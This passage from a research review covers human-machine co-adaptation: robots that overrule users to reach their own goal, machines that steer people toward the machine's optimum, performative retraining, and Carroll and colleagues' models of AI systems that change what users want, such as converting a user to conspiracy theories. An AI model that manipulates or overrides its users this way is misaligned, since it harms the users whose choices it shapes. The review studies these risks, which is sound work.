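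The result can be different near the bottle. If the arm is three steps from its own goal, the robot loses 0.96 and gains 1 by overruling a user who will never switch. This also happened in the simulations when some completely stubborn users began by steering straight ahead. By the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, the arm was so close to its own goal that it carried on. Under this model, the robot tends to give way to stubborn users but isn't guaranteed to.

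The designer sets the penalty, and its size determines how much the user's objection counts. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot could disagree with the user for nine steps and still end with a net gain.

### Steering people towards the other bottle

In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to make a real robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person first chose which bottle the arm should take, and the researchers then programmed the other as the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. A fixed robot always went to its own bottle. A one-way robot adapted to the user by helping with whichever bottle the user wanted. A mutually adaptive robot used the model described above.

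Nine of the 16 people with the mutually adaptive robot took the robot's bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. With the one-way robot, only 2 of 17 people changed bottles. All of them had first wanted the other bottle, so this is good evidence that the robot's behaviour caused most of the switches.

Team performance, measured as the average reward, was highest with the fixed robot, lower with the mutually adaptive one and lowest with the one-way robot, and both differences were statistically significant. But the scoring made this order likely from the start, because the "better" bottle was whichever one the user hadn't chosen, and the two stood symmetrically on the table. The higher score is evidence that people changed their choice, but not that they gained anything from it.

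The trust results are harder to interpret. People rated their trust in the mutually adaptive robot at an average of 3.94 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than for the fixed robot. The one-way robot scored highest, but its lead over the mutually adaptive robot wasn't statistically significant. With 16 and 17 people in those two groups, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The researchers also warned people in both adaptive conditions that the robot might not follow their inputs. The paper mentions no such warning for the fixed robot, so surprise may partly explain its low score.

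The table-carrying study is more informative on this point. It compared the mutually adaptive robot with one that learned the user's preference by swapping roles with the user during training. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people rated the mutually adaptive robot no more than half a point worse than the other on a five-point scale, including on trustworthiness. Of the people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 57 percent switched to its plan, compared with 26 percent of those whose robot had learned their preference. However, the 69 participants clicked buttons and watched videos of a table turning, so they had less at stake than someone holding a real one.

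### Who gives way, and what they learn from it

Nikolaidis and colleagues then had 43 people repeat the table task, resetting the robot's estimate of α halfway through. People were more likely to switch to the robot's plan if they trusted it at the start and had little confidence in their own ability. This is reasonable if the robot knows better, but it also means that the people who are easiest to steer are the least likely to notice when the robot is wrong.

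The researchers expected that people who had refused to switch would trust the robot more after it gave way, and so would be more willing to switch later. Their trust did rise, but only 13 percent of them switched in the second half. They had also become more confident, since their own plan had just worked.

Another 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to switch in the table task, 79 percent also refused in the hallway, compared with half of those who had switched. Some explained that the robot had given way before and would do so again. One expected the robot to work it out eventually, "so I stood my ground". The link between the two tasks was weak, and some people simply thought that people should walk on the right.

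These answers suggest that α in these experiments depended partly on what the robot did earlier, whereas the model treats it as a fixed trait of the person during a task. A robot that gives way keeps its user's trust but also teaches the user to hold out next time, even when the robot's plan is better. To predict how a new user will respond, the robot would need to know what that person had learned from other robots.

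### If the robot is wrong about the goal

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the robot which goal was best, and the method does not check whether they were right. If someone swapped the rewards, the robot would estimate α in the same way and steer the same adaptable people towards the worse goal.

As a hypothetical calculation, suppose nine of 16 users switch, as in the last trial with the bottles. If the robot's bottle is worth 11, the average result is 10.56, slightly better than the 10 that everyone would get from a robot that simply followed. If the robot's bottle is worth only 5, perhaps because it is cracked, the average drops to 7.19. The seven users who refuse to switch get 10 in both cases, which is 1 less than they would get by switching if the robot is right and 5 more if it is wrong.

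Trust doesn't help users tell these cases apart. In *Active interaction strategy generation for human-robot collaboration based on trust*, Guo, Yi and colleagues (2025) treat trust as useful because it reduces people's resistance to a robot, which makes a task more likely to succeed. But if the robot's goal is wrong, less resistance makes failure more likely. The people in the bottle experiment couldn't find out whether the robot's choice was better, so their ratings can't show whether their trust was appropriate.

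There is still a good case for letting a robot disagree with its user. If a robot detects that a grip will slip, for example, it would serve its user badly by staying quiet. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots increasingly have information that people lack, and it allows the robot's reward to differ from the person's. In the previous section's assistance games, by contrast, both players receive the human's reward.

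The method of persuasion matters too. In a task from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot doesn't know where a green bin is. If it reaches for a nearby bottle, it may push the green bin and knock a blue one off the table. People don't know about this blind spot at first, but a person who sees the blue bin fall learns of it and can decide to move the green bin first. The overview by Nikolaidis and colleagues describes a model in which a robot may even deliberately fail in order to teach its partner something. In the bottle experiment, people learned only that the arm kept moving towards the other bottle, so they could give in to the robot but had no reason to think it was right.

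### Real users over days and weeks

Recent work mostly leaves the choice of goal with the user. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes systems in which the person supplies the intent and "retains final authority" while the machine handles stability, obstacles and fine movement. Users still notice when a robot works against them. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 users preferred the new method to the alternatives. They complained that one alternative often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.

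Assistance may also matter most to people who steer badly. *Assistron* (2026) reports that users who were slower with a plain joystick saved more time with assistance (correlation 0.76). Some of that correlation would appear even if assistance helped everyone equally, because a person who is slow by chance on the unassisted run will tend to show a larger time saving.

Such experiments are usually too short to show how a pair develops. In the main study of *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), which tested a robotic hand, each participant completed three trials. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people through three weekly sessions with a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum. When people blocked the way, users could speak to them directly or press a button to make the robot ask them to move. The table shows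 how often each user had the robot speak for them, including requests for help with obstacles.

| User | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A test that ended after the first week would have given badly wrong results for P5 and P6. P1 had always wanted to do what sighted people do and relied on the robot mainly when the museum was noisy. Crowds varied from week to week, so noise may also explain some of the other changes.

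The users also learned to interpret the robot's movements. P2 came to understand that when it moved back and forth in small steps, it was searching for a way through, so she waited. Waiting was often sensible, but in the third week the robot got completely stuck at a slanted wall several times, and someone had to move it by hand. A patient user therefore still has to recognise when the robot has stopped making progress. The robot's functions stayed the same throughout, so only the users adapted.

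The user and the robot system both changed during a twelve-day home study. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, gave a 39-year-old man with no hand function two forearm sleeves that detect faint muscle signals. Software translated the signals into commands for a mobile robot. The researchers retrained this software about twice a day, cut the right-hand gestures from five to three because the software confused some of them, and added camera views after the man had trouble judging distances.

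The user adapted as well. The robot's vision system once mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which was partly why that attempt took 75 seconds longer than steering without assistance. He learned to place objects where the camera could see them and to ask for the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup". Fetching a drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds without assistance and 517 on average with it. That comparison is based on three attempts by one person, and the assistance was introduced late in the study, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

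Yang and colleagues also divided control differently from the 2017 model. During assisted driving between rooms, the robot follows its planned route only while the user signals it to move. If the user and the planner choose different directions, the robot follows the user's command. It never tries to change where the user wants to go. Near an obstacle, a separate monitor slows the robot's base and stops it if necessary, even if the user tells it to continue. The monitor didn't cover the arm, which at one point touched the user's torso after a steering error. He wasn't hurt, and a researcher was nearby to stop the robot.

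## Where does mutual adaptation settle, and who benefits?

A person and a machine that keep adjusting to each other may eventually stop changing, a state game theorists call an equilibrium. One pair can have several equilibria, and some may be much better for the person than others.

### Three ways to settle

In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing its own action while the other's stays the same, but both may still be worse off than they could be. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play a physical version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both lose if both do. The pairs mostly settled at the Nash equilibrium. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

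In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party (the leader) acts first, knowing how the other (the follower) will respond. The follower then does what is best for itself.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a policy instead of a single action, and designs it so that the follower's best response is the one the leader prefers. Similarly, a shop that offers free delivery on large orders lets customers choose freely, but from options the shop has arranged.

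### A game with known equilibria

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which these outcomes lie at different points, so that researchers can tell which one a pair has reached. The person chooses a position h by moving a cursor left or right, and the machine chooses a position m. Each has a cost to keep low:

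Person: c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

Machine: c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

The two goals are neither identical nor opposed. To find the person's best response to a fixed m, take the slope of c_H as h changes and set it to zero:

h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so h = m/3 − 2/15

The same step for the machine gives m − h = 0, so its best response is to match the person's position. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

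Now suppose the machine matches every movement immediately. The person's cost then depends on h alone, because m always equals h:

c_H = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. The person does better here because moving the cursor also moves the machine. Putting each pair of positions into the two formulas gives these costs:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
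|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly predicts the other's responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### Three machines, three results

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 different people in each. Participants saw a bar whose height showed their current cost, and their only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. They couldn't see the machine's position.

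In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved some fraction of the way towards the person's position. The researchers tried seven fractions, from 0, where the machine stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied the person immediately. With the slowest machine, people settled near the Nash equilibrium, and with the fastest, near the point where the person leads. According to the formulas, this shift cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's unchanged.

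People could lead without knowing it. If the machine reacts quickly enough, someone who nudges the cursor and watches the bar sees the combined effect of the nudge and the machine's reaction. The result depends on people learning this way. If they had instead adjusted their position by calculating the slope of their cost with m held fixed, a faster machine would not have moved the resting point.

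In the second experiment, the machine also estimated how the person responded to it. It followed a policy of the form m = Lh, where L sets how strongly it reacts, then repeated the trial with a small constant added to m. It used the change in the person's position to estimate their responsiveness, then chose the best L for that estimate. Over ten rounds, play moved towards the point where each side correctly predicts the other. The shift favoured the person and raised the machine's cost, even though each update was the machine's best reply to its latest estimate. The change in the machine's policy was statistically significant, but the change in the players' positions was not.

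The third machine used a simpler method. It played two trials with slightly different values of L, compared its own costs, and adjusted L in the direction that lowered them. Play started at the point where the person leads and moved towards the machine's optimum, where h and m are both 0.

The person's cost function shows how this works. If the machine uses L = 5/11, substituting m = (5/11)h makes the terms in h cancel and leaves approximately

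c_H = 0.096 + 0.397h²

Any movement away from 0 now makes the bar taller, so a person who responds perfectly stays at 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. By the last round, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from their minimum, though its values of L still differed significantly from 5/11. Chasnov and colleagues obtained similar results when they started the machine from a different policy, gave it other optima, or used cost functions of another shape.

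Whether the third machine harmed people depends on the comparison. People's cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, which is higher than the 0.080 they would have if they led, but lower than the 0.144 they would have with a machine that stayed at −0.2. Someone who watched only the final trial would see a settled machine and a person making the best available choice, and could not tell that a different machine policy would have served the person better.

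The machine also never estimated what the person wanted, though other systems do. The controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* estimated how much weight each of ten participants gave to following a target. The estimate rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when participants were active and fell rapidly when they became passive. Such estimates can help a machine assist people, but Chasnov and colleagues' result shows that a machine can steer people without them. Hiding users' preferences from a system would therefore not prevent it from steering them, as long as it can try different policies and measure how well each one meets its own objective.

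This evidence can support either view of safety. The cost functions were the same in all three experiments, so changing the machine's learning rule alone changed who benefited. But the effect of each rule depended on how people learn. Chasnov and colleagues point out that people could also have reasoned about the machine's policy, and the machine might then have responded with more elaborate reasoning of its own, but they saw no such escalation. The opponent was hidden, the goal never changed, and participants had only 20 seconds per trial in the last two experiments. The next section discusses the further problems that arise when a system changes what people want as well as what they do.

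### More information, worse choices

A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the display matters as well as the machine. It repeated the first experiment with cursors that could move in two dimensions and 30 people in each version. Machines that adapted faster again moved play from the Nash equilibrium towards the point where the person leads, and people's costs fell.

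Another 30 people saw a small heat map around the cursor, which showed what nearby positions would cost if the machine stayed where it was. The map was accurate and more detailed than a single number, but it left out the machine's reaction and moved people's choices back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the map when the machine was slow, and more on the actual cost at the cursor when the machine was fast and the map's predictions kept proving wrong.

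Similarly, an explanation of a chatbot's current answer could help a user judge that answer but leave out how the chatbot will change in response to the user's decision.

### Can a fixed system do as well?

If co-adaptation can go wrong, a designer might prefer to let only the user adapt. Researchers can study this choice with brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and use software called a decoder to translate it into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. Users learn to produce activity that the decoder translates correctly, and the decoder can also learn to translate the activity they already produce.

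*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under certain assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder with a user who has fully learned to use it. Co-adaptation ends with one decoder and one user strategy, so a designer who can calculate the best pair in advance can install that decoder immediately and leave the user to learn the matching strategy.

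Co-adaptation may even miss the best combination when both sides want the same thing. In this invented example, the numbers are cursor errors, so lower is better:

| | User strategy 1 | User strategy 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decoder A | 4 | 6 |
| Decoder B | 5 | 2 |

A pair that starts with decoder A and strategy 1 has an error of 4. The error rises to 6 if only the user changes and to 5 if only the decoder changes, so a pair that changes one side at a time and accepts only improvements stays at 4. If the designer installs decoder B and keeps it fixed, the error starts at 5, but the user can then reduce it to 2 by switching strategy.

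In their calculation, Merel and colleagues assume that the designer knows the noise in the brain signals, the statistics of the movements the user will intend, and the limits on what the user can learn. They measure success by the average squared error between the intended and actual movement, and assume that the user also wants to minimise this error. They compare only end results, so they ignore how long and tiring the learning is. Their result doesn't cover a user whose signals drift over the years, who never finds the best strategy, or whose goals the designer can't specify. They acknowledge that unknown goals and learning limits could make their method fail, but add that the same unknowns make adaptive decoders hard to tune.

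*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) drops the assumptions that the user's goal is known and that the user acts optimally. Body-machine interfaces turn body movements, such as shoulder movements, into a smaller number of control signals. In De Santis's simulations, the interface adapts to preserve as much of the user's movement as possible, while the simulated user repeats movements that produce a visible effect. De Santis reports that co-adaptation did better than user learning alone.

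This doesn't contradict Merel and colleagues, because De Santis did not compare co-adaptation with an ideal decoder calculated in advance. De Santis also measured success differently, as the share of a movement's power that reached the device, whatever the user was trying to do. For example, if a movement has components of 3 and 4 and only the first reaches the device, the share is 9/25, or 36 percent. A higher share makes a device more responsive but doesn't ensure that a cursor reaches its target.

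Merel and colleagues' result is encouraging for someone who places safety in the model, because where the assumptions hold, a developer can choose one system, test it thoroughly and leave it unchanged. Finding the best fixed decoder still requires a model of how the user will learn. The assumptions are much harder to satisfy for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer can't reduce years of varied use to one known error measure.

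### Retraining on behaviour the system caused

Another difficulty with retraining a system on its users' behaviour is that the system may have caused some of that behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

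They distinguish two standards for such a model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, ℓ for its loss (a measure of error or cost), and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use a model with those settings. A performatively stable model has the settings θₛ that minimise

E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where the data z come from D(θₛ)

It is the best model for the behaviour it has itself produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the settings that minimise

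E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where the data z come from D(θ)

Here each candidate model is judged by the behaviour it would itself produce. A model can meet the first standard and still be worse than one that nobody has deployed.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one possible. The same mathematics applies to a hypothetical coding assistant. Let θ, from 0 to 1, be how much the assistant explains, and let z be how closely the user reads. The value of an explanation is θz − ½θ², where the first term is the benefit of what the user reads and the second is the time the explanation takes. The user reads more closely when the assistant explains more, with z = 0.75θ.

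The developer doesn't know this rule. After each release, the developer measures z and chooses the θ with the highest value for that z, which is θ = z.

| Release | Explanation θ | Reading z | Actual value | Value the developer expects from the next release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

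Each update looks like an improvement when measured on the latest data. But once the assistant explains less, the user reads less, and the actual value falls. Eventually the assistant explains nothing, the user reads nothing, and the value is 0. The process has converged and the two parties no longer hinder each other, but the first release had the highest value.

At that point the developer can't see the mistake in its data, because explanations are worthless to a user who doesn't read them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such stable points to echo chambers, since the data there "do not refute the optimality of the model". To discover the better option, the developer would have to bring back full explanations and wait for the user to start reading them again.

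Sometimes the stable model is the best one. If the user responded more weakly, with z = 0.3θ, the drawbacks of explanations would outweigh their benefits at every level, and retraining would rightly eliminate them. The assistant ends up in the same state in both cases. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond weakly and the loss rises steeply enough away from its minimum. Miller and colleagues show that without these conditions, this guarantee can be too loose to be useful.

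### Optimal for the system's score

A performatively optimal model isn't necessarily good for people either, because the loss may measure something they don't care about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can reduce its loss by learning to predict people as they are or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour.

A loan example with invented numbers, adapted from a coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues, shows the difference between stable and optimal forecasts. Suppose 60 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50 percent chance of default, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises their default rate by 0.3 points. The stable forecast is 64.3 percent, because exactly that share then default. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is 75 percent, although only 67.5 percent then default. It misses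 the actual default rate, but its error is 0.225 instead of 0.230 because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Choosing the optimal forecast over the stable one therefore improves the bank's score while more of these borrowers default. In a mirror-image group, where 40 percent would default at a forecast of 50 percent, the same choice also improves the bank's score, but fewer borrowers default.

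Steering isn't always harmful. In the assistant example, the best policy is to give full explanations, which lead the user to read more. Whether steering serves the user depends on what the loss measures.

### What retraining tends to find

Stability may be easy to achieve. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of standard learning algorithms reaches performative stability without tight conditions on how people respond. This is useful to engineers who want predictable systems, but it also means that stability is weak evidence that a system is good.

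Hardt (2026) reaches a more optimistic result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which includes chatbots and AI assistants among the systems that change their own data. Hardt assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't influence, such as a video's quality. Suppose that quality contributes 1 unit of watch time, and that each unit the platform predicts adds 3 more because the platform then displays the video more prominently. Starting from a prediction of 0, plain retraining gives predictions of 1, 4, 13 and so on without limit. If the developer adds a strong enough penalty for large predictions, the predictions settle, for example at 0.25. With the same penalty, the prediction for a video whose quality contributes 0.8 units settles at 0.20, so the predictions still rank the two videos correctly, even though the platform's influence is stronger than the effect of quality.

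The ranking can be wrong if prominence influences some items more than others. Suppose prominence adds nothing to the better video's watch time but still adds 3 units per predicted unit to the worse one's. With the same penalty, the better video settles at 0.14 and the worse one at 0.20. Retraining still converges, but the platform now favours the video whose audience it can influence more. An assistant's developer faces a similar uncertainty if some users' approval depends mostly on whether the code works and others' on how confidently the assistant presents it.

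## If an AI system changes what its user wants, which wants should it serve?

In the previous section's cursor game, a machine changed what people did but not what they were trying to minimize. An assistant that someone uses for months can also change how that person judges the results. Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to ask whether the assistant should serve Alice's earlier wants or her later ones. The question gets harder if the assistant has spent those months soothing her worries about her health, because it has then helped create her later wish.

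### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues replace the usual fixed reward function with a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes step-by-step choices: the system observes the state of the world, s, and takes an action, a, which earns a reward and affects the next state, s′. The dynamic version adds the person's evaluative state, θ, meaning everything about the person that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the assistance games described earlier, θ stood for a fixed goal. Here it can change at every step, according to

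T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability of each possible next world state and next evaluative state. Because the action a appears in this formula, the system helps to determine how the person will judge things later. The reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so two evaluative states can score the same step differently. A person can also judge steps that will happen when they are in another state. Someone sober, for example, may have firm views about what a bartender should serve them once they're drunk.

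Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach. More data about the person wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designer knows every possible judgement and what would cause it, but someone still has to decide which judgements count.

### Three steps with Bob

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores each step at −100 if he is shown theories and 10 if he isn't. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores each step at 100 if he is shown theories and −100 if he isn't. Bob starts in his natural state, and the table gives his total scores over three steps.

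| Policy | Bob's score at each step | Total by his judgement at the time | Total by his natural judgement | Total by his changed judgement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Show theories | −100, 100, 100 | 100 | −300 | 300 |

The middle column is the real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's judgement at that step. A recommender system that maximises total clicks does roughly the same, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Converting Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so a system maximising real-time reward would convert him, even though its objective includes no reward for changing him. Over only two steps, it would leave him alone, because converting him would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20.

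Carroll and colleagues call this an influence incentive. An objective creates one if every optimal policy for it makes the person's judgement develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible judgements and the change from one to the other is permanent. Maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours making the change if the changed person would give a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could.

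The incentive also depends on how persuadable the user is. Suppose the first showing may fail to convert Bob, in which case the system does nothing from then on. Over three steps, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 61 percent, but over ten steps, a 14 percent chance is enough. Like the robot arm in the bottle experiment, a system with this objective may therefore leave stubborn users alone and try to convert persuadable ones.

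Shortening the planning period does not always help. A system that plans only one step ahead will show users clickbait, because clickbait scores well immediately and loses their trust only later. Planning further ahead can allow the system to learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

### Holding the system to the first judgement

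A designer might try to remove the incentive by scoring every step according to the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist then scores −300. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, showing him theories scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300, so the system will keep showing them. Even if Bob later returned to his natural state by chance and asked it to stop, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him again.

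Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring Bob's preferences again every few months might not end it, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same. They describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If its developer measures a user's preferences while the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even though the user would otherwise have come to question them.

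A system that always follows a person's first judgement can also lead that person to reject it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition urges him to take up poetry. Once he does, he scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

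### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Judgement that scores each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement at that moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The judgement the person ends up with | Converts Bob even in a single step |
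| Initial reward | The judgement the person starts with | Locks in a bad start; makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current judgement, provided the system doesn't alter how judgement develops | Rules out welcome influence; often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current judgement, one step ahead | Serves clickbait; handles long tasks badly |
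| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could reach, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final reward, because raters score an answer after reading it. If the answer has misled them, they score it with their misled judgement. This gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because their judgement before the influence doesn't count at all.

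The natural shifts reward protects Bob better, because it works even if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. Without the system, he would return to his natural state. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the reward still counts his ambition. It also doesn't reward a system for improving people's judgement beyond what they would have managed alone, which is much of the point of a tutor or a therapist.

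The idea of a privileged reward has a long history in philosophy. In one version, the system serves what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. No developer can ask people in that state, so someone has to guess what they would want. Derek's case also shows that a system can push a person away from whichever judgement the designer has privileged.

### Giving every version of the person a veto

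Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between judgements. It considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning the person would rate them at least as highly as doing nothing in every evaluative state they could reach. From these, it picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other unambiguously desirable policy is better by one judgement without being worse by another.

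With Bob, the natural judgement gives 30 to doing nothing and less to everything else, so it vetoes every alternative. That seems right for Bob, but the veto also blocks help that most people would welcome if even one reachable version of the person would object. A more persuasive system can bring about more versions of its user, so it may face more vetoes.

The rule can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because all his possible selves prefer drinking two units to drinking one. Yet Charlie's own score falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries more and still misses his target. His anxious self approves only because it would rate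 his old habit even lower. Approval from all his possible selves therefore doesn't guarantee that he will be happier.

Carroll and colleagues' most basic objection applies to every formula of this kind. Their second example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she hates the nudges. Once she is energised, she wants to be nudged, even when she is tired again. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, but an objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. Distinguishing the two cases requires something outside the model, such as whether the influence works by deceiving the person. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

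### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it. They draw on psychology and economics to argue that people often form preferences while choosing, using tools or answering questions, so even asking what someone wants can affect the answer. They also criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too readily. They overstate this when they say that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction always survives the veto, but the rule ranks persuasion higher in Charlie's case.

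Their framework, Constructive Alignment, has the system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being over a whole trajectory, subject to five constraints. The system should not set the user's short-term wants against their deeper commitments. At the end, the user should still endorse what happened. The system must limit how far and how fast it shifts preferences relative to a baseline. It must not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open.

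Bob and Diana make a good test because no formula that uses only the rewards can distinguish their cases. The constraint on factual beliefs can, because showing Bob the conspiracy theories violates it if they are false, while nudging Diana to exercise tells her nothing untrue. This improves on Carroll and colleagues' model, which merges beliefs with everything else in θ.

The other constraints do less to separate Bob's case from Diana's. Bob passes the endorsement test because Kanwal and Tran apply it from the person's final state, and the converted Bob is delighted. The limit on influence can't separate the two cases either. If 0 stands for the original judgement and 1 for the changed one, three steps of influence add up to a shift of 3 for both Bob and Diana. A limit of 2 would forbid both policies, and a limit of 3 would allow both. The designer could compare Diana with someone who has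 a human trainer, so that ordinary nudges count as no influence, but then the choice of baseline would decide which policy is allowed.

The limit also has a technical gap because it applies to the average preference state. Pushing a user to one of two opposite extremes with equal probability can therefore register as no shift. If a developer averaged over all users, a complete change in 2 percent of them would register as a shift of only 0.02.

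Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they do not specify the baseline, the budgets or the measures. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing course involves addiction or violence. Their proposal therefore gives clear guidance where the system would spread falsehoods. In other cases, they ask designers to state and defend the value judgements that are implicit in most current systems.

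### Has the user's belief changed, or the user's taste?

How much this matters depends on how far AI systems change people, and studies of that question measure different things. Suppose an assistant wrongly reports that the local fish is contaminated. If a user stops ordering fish because they believe the report, a correction should lead them to order it again. But if the report has made them dislike fish, their taste has changed, and correcting the report won't restore it. Someone who rates health as more important just after a chat about diets may have changed neither their beliefs nor their tastes, since the chat may only have brought health to mind.

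The clearest evidence concerns judgements of fact. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. First, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people classified 53 percent of them as sad. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified 65 percent as sad. The model enlarged the bias because the answers were inconsistent, and favouring the more common one helped it predict them. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53 percent of which were "sad", it classified every set as sad.

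A new group then judged 300 sets, answering each one before seeing the model's answer. The share they called sad rose from 49.9 percent before these trials to 61.4 percent in the last block. Since they answered first, they couldn't have been copying, and must have absorbed the bias from earlier trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. The label also mattered. The share in the last block was 55.3 percent when the researchers described the model as a person, and 54.6 percent when they described people's answers as an AI's.

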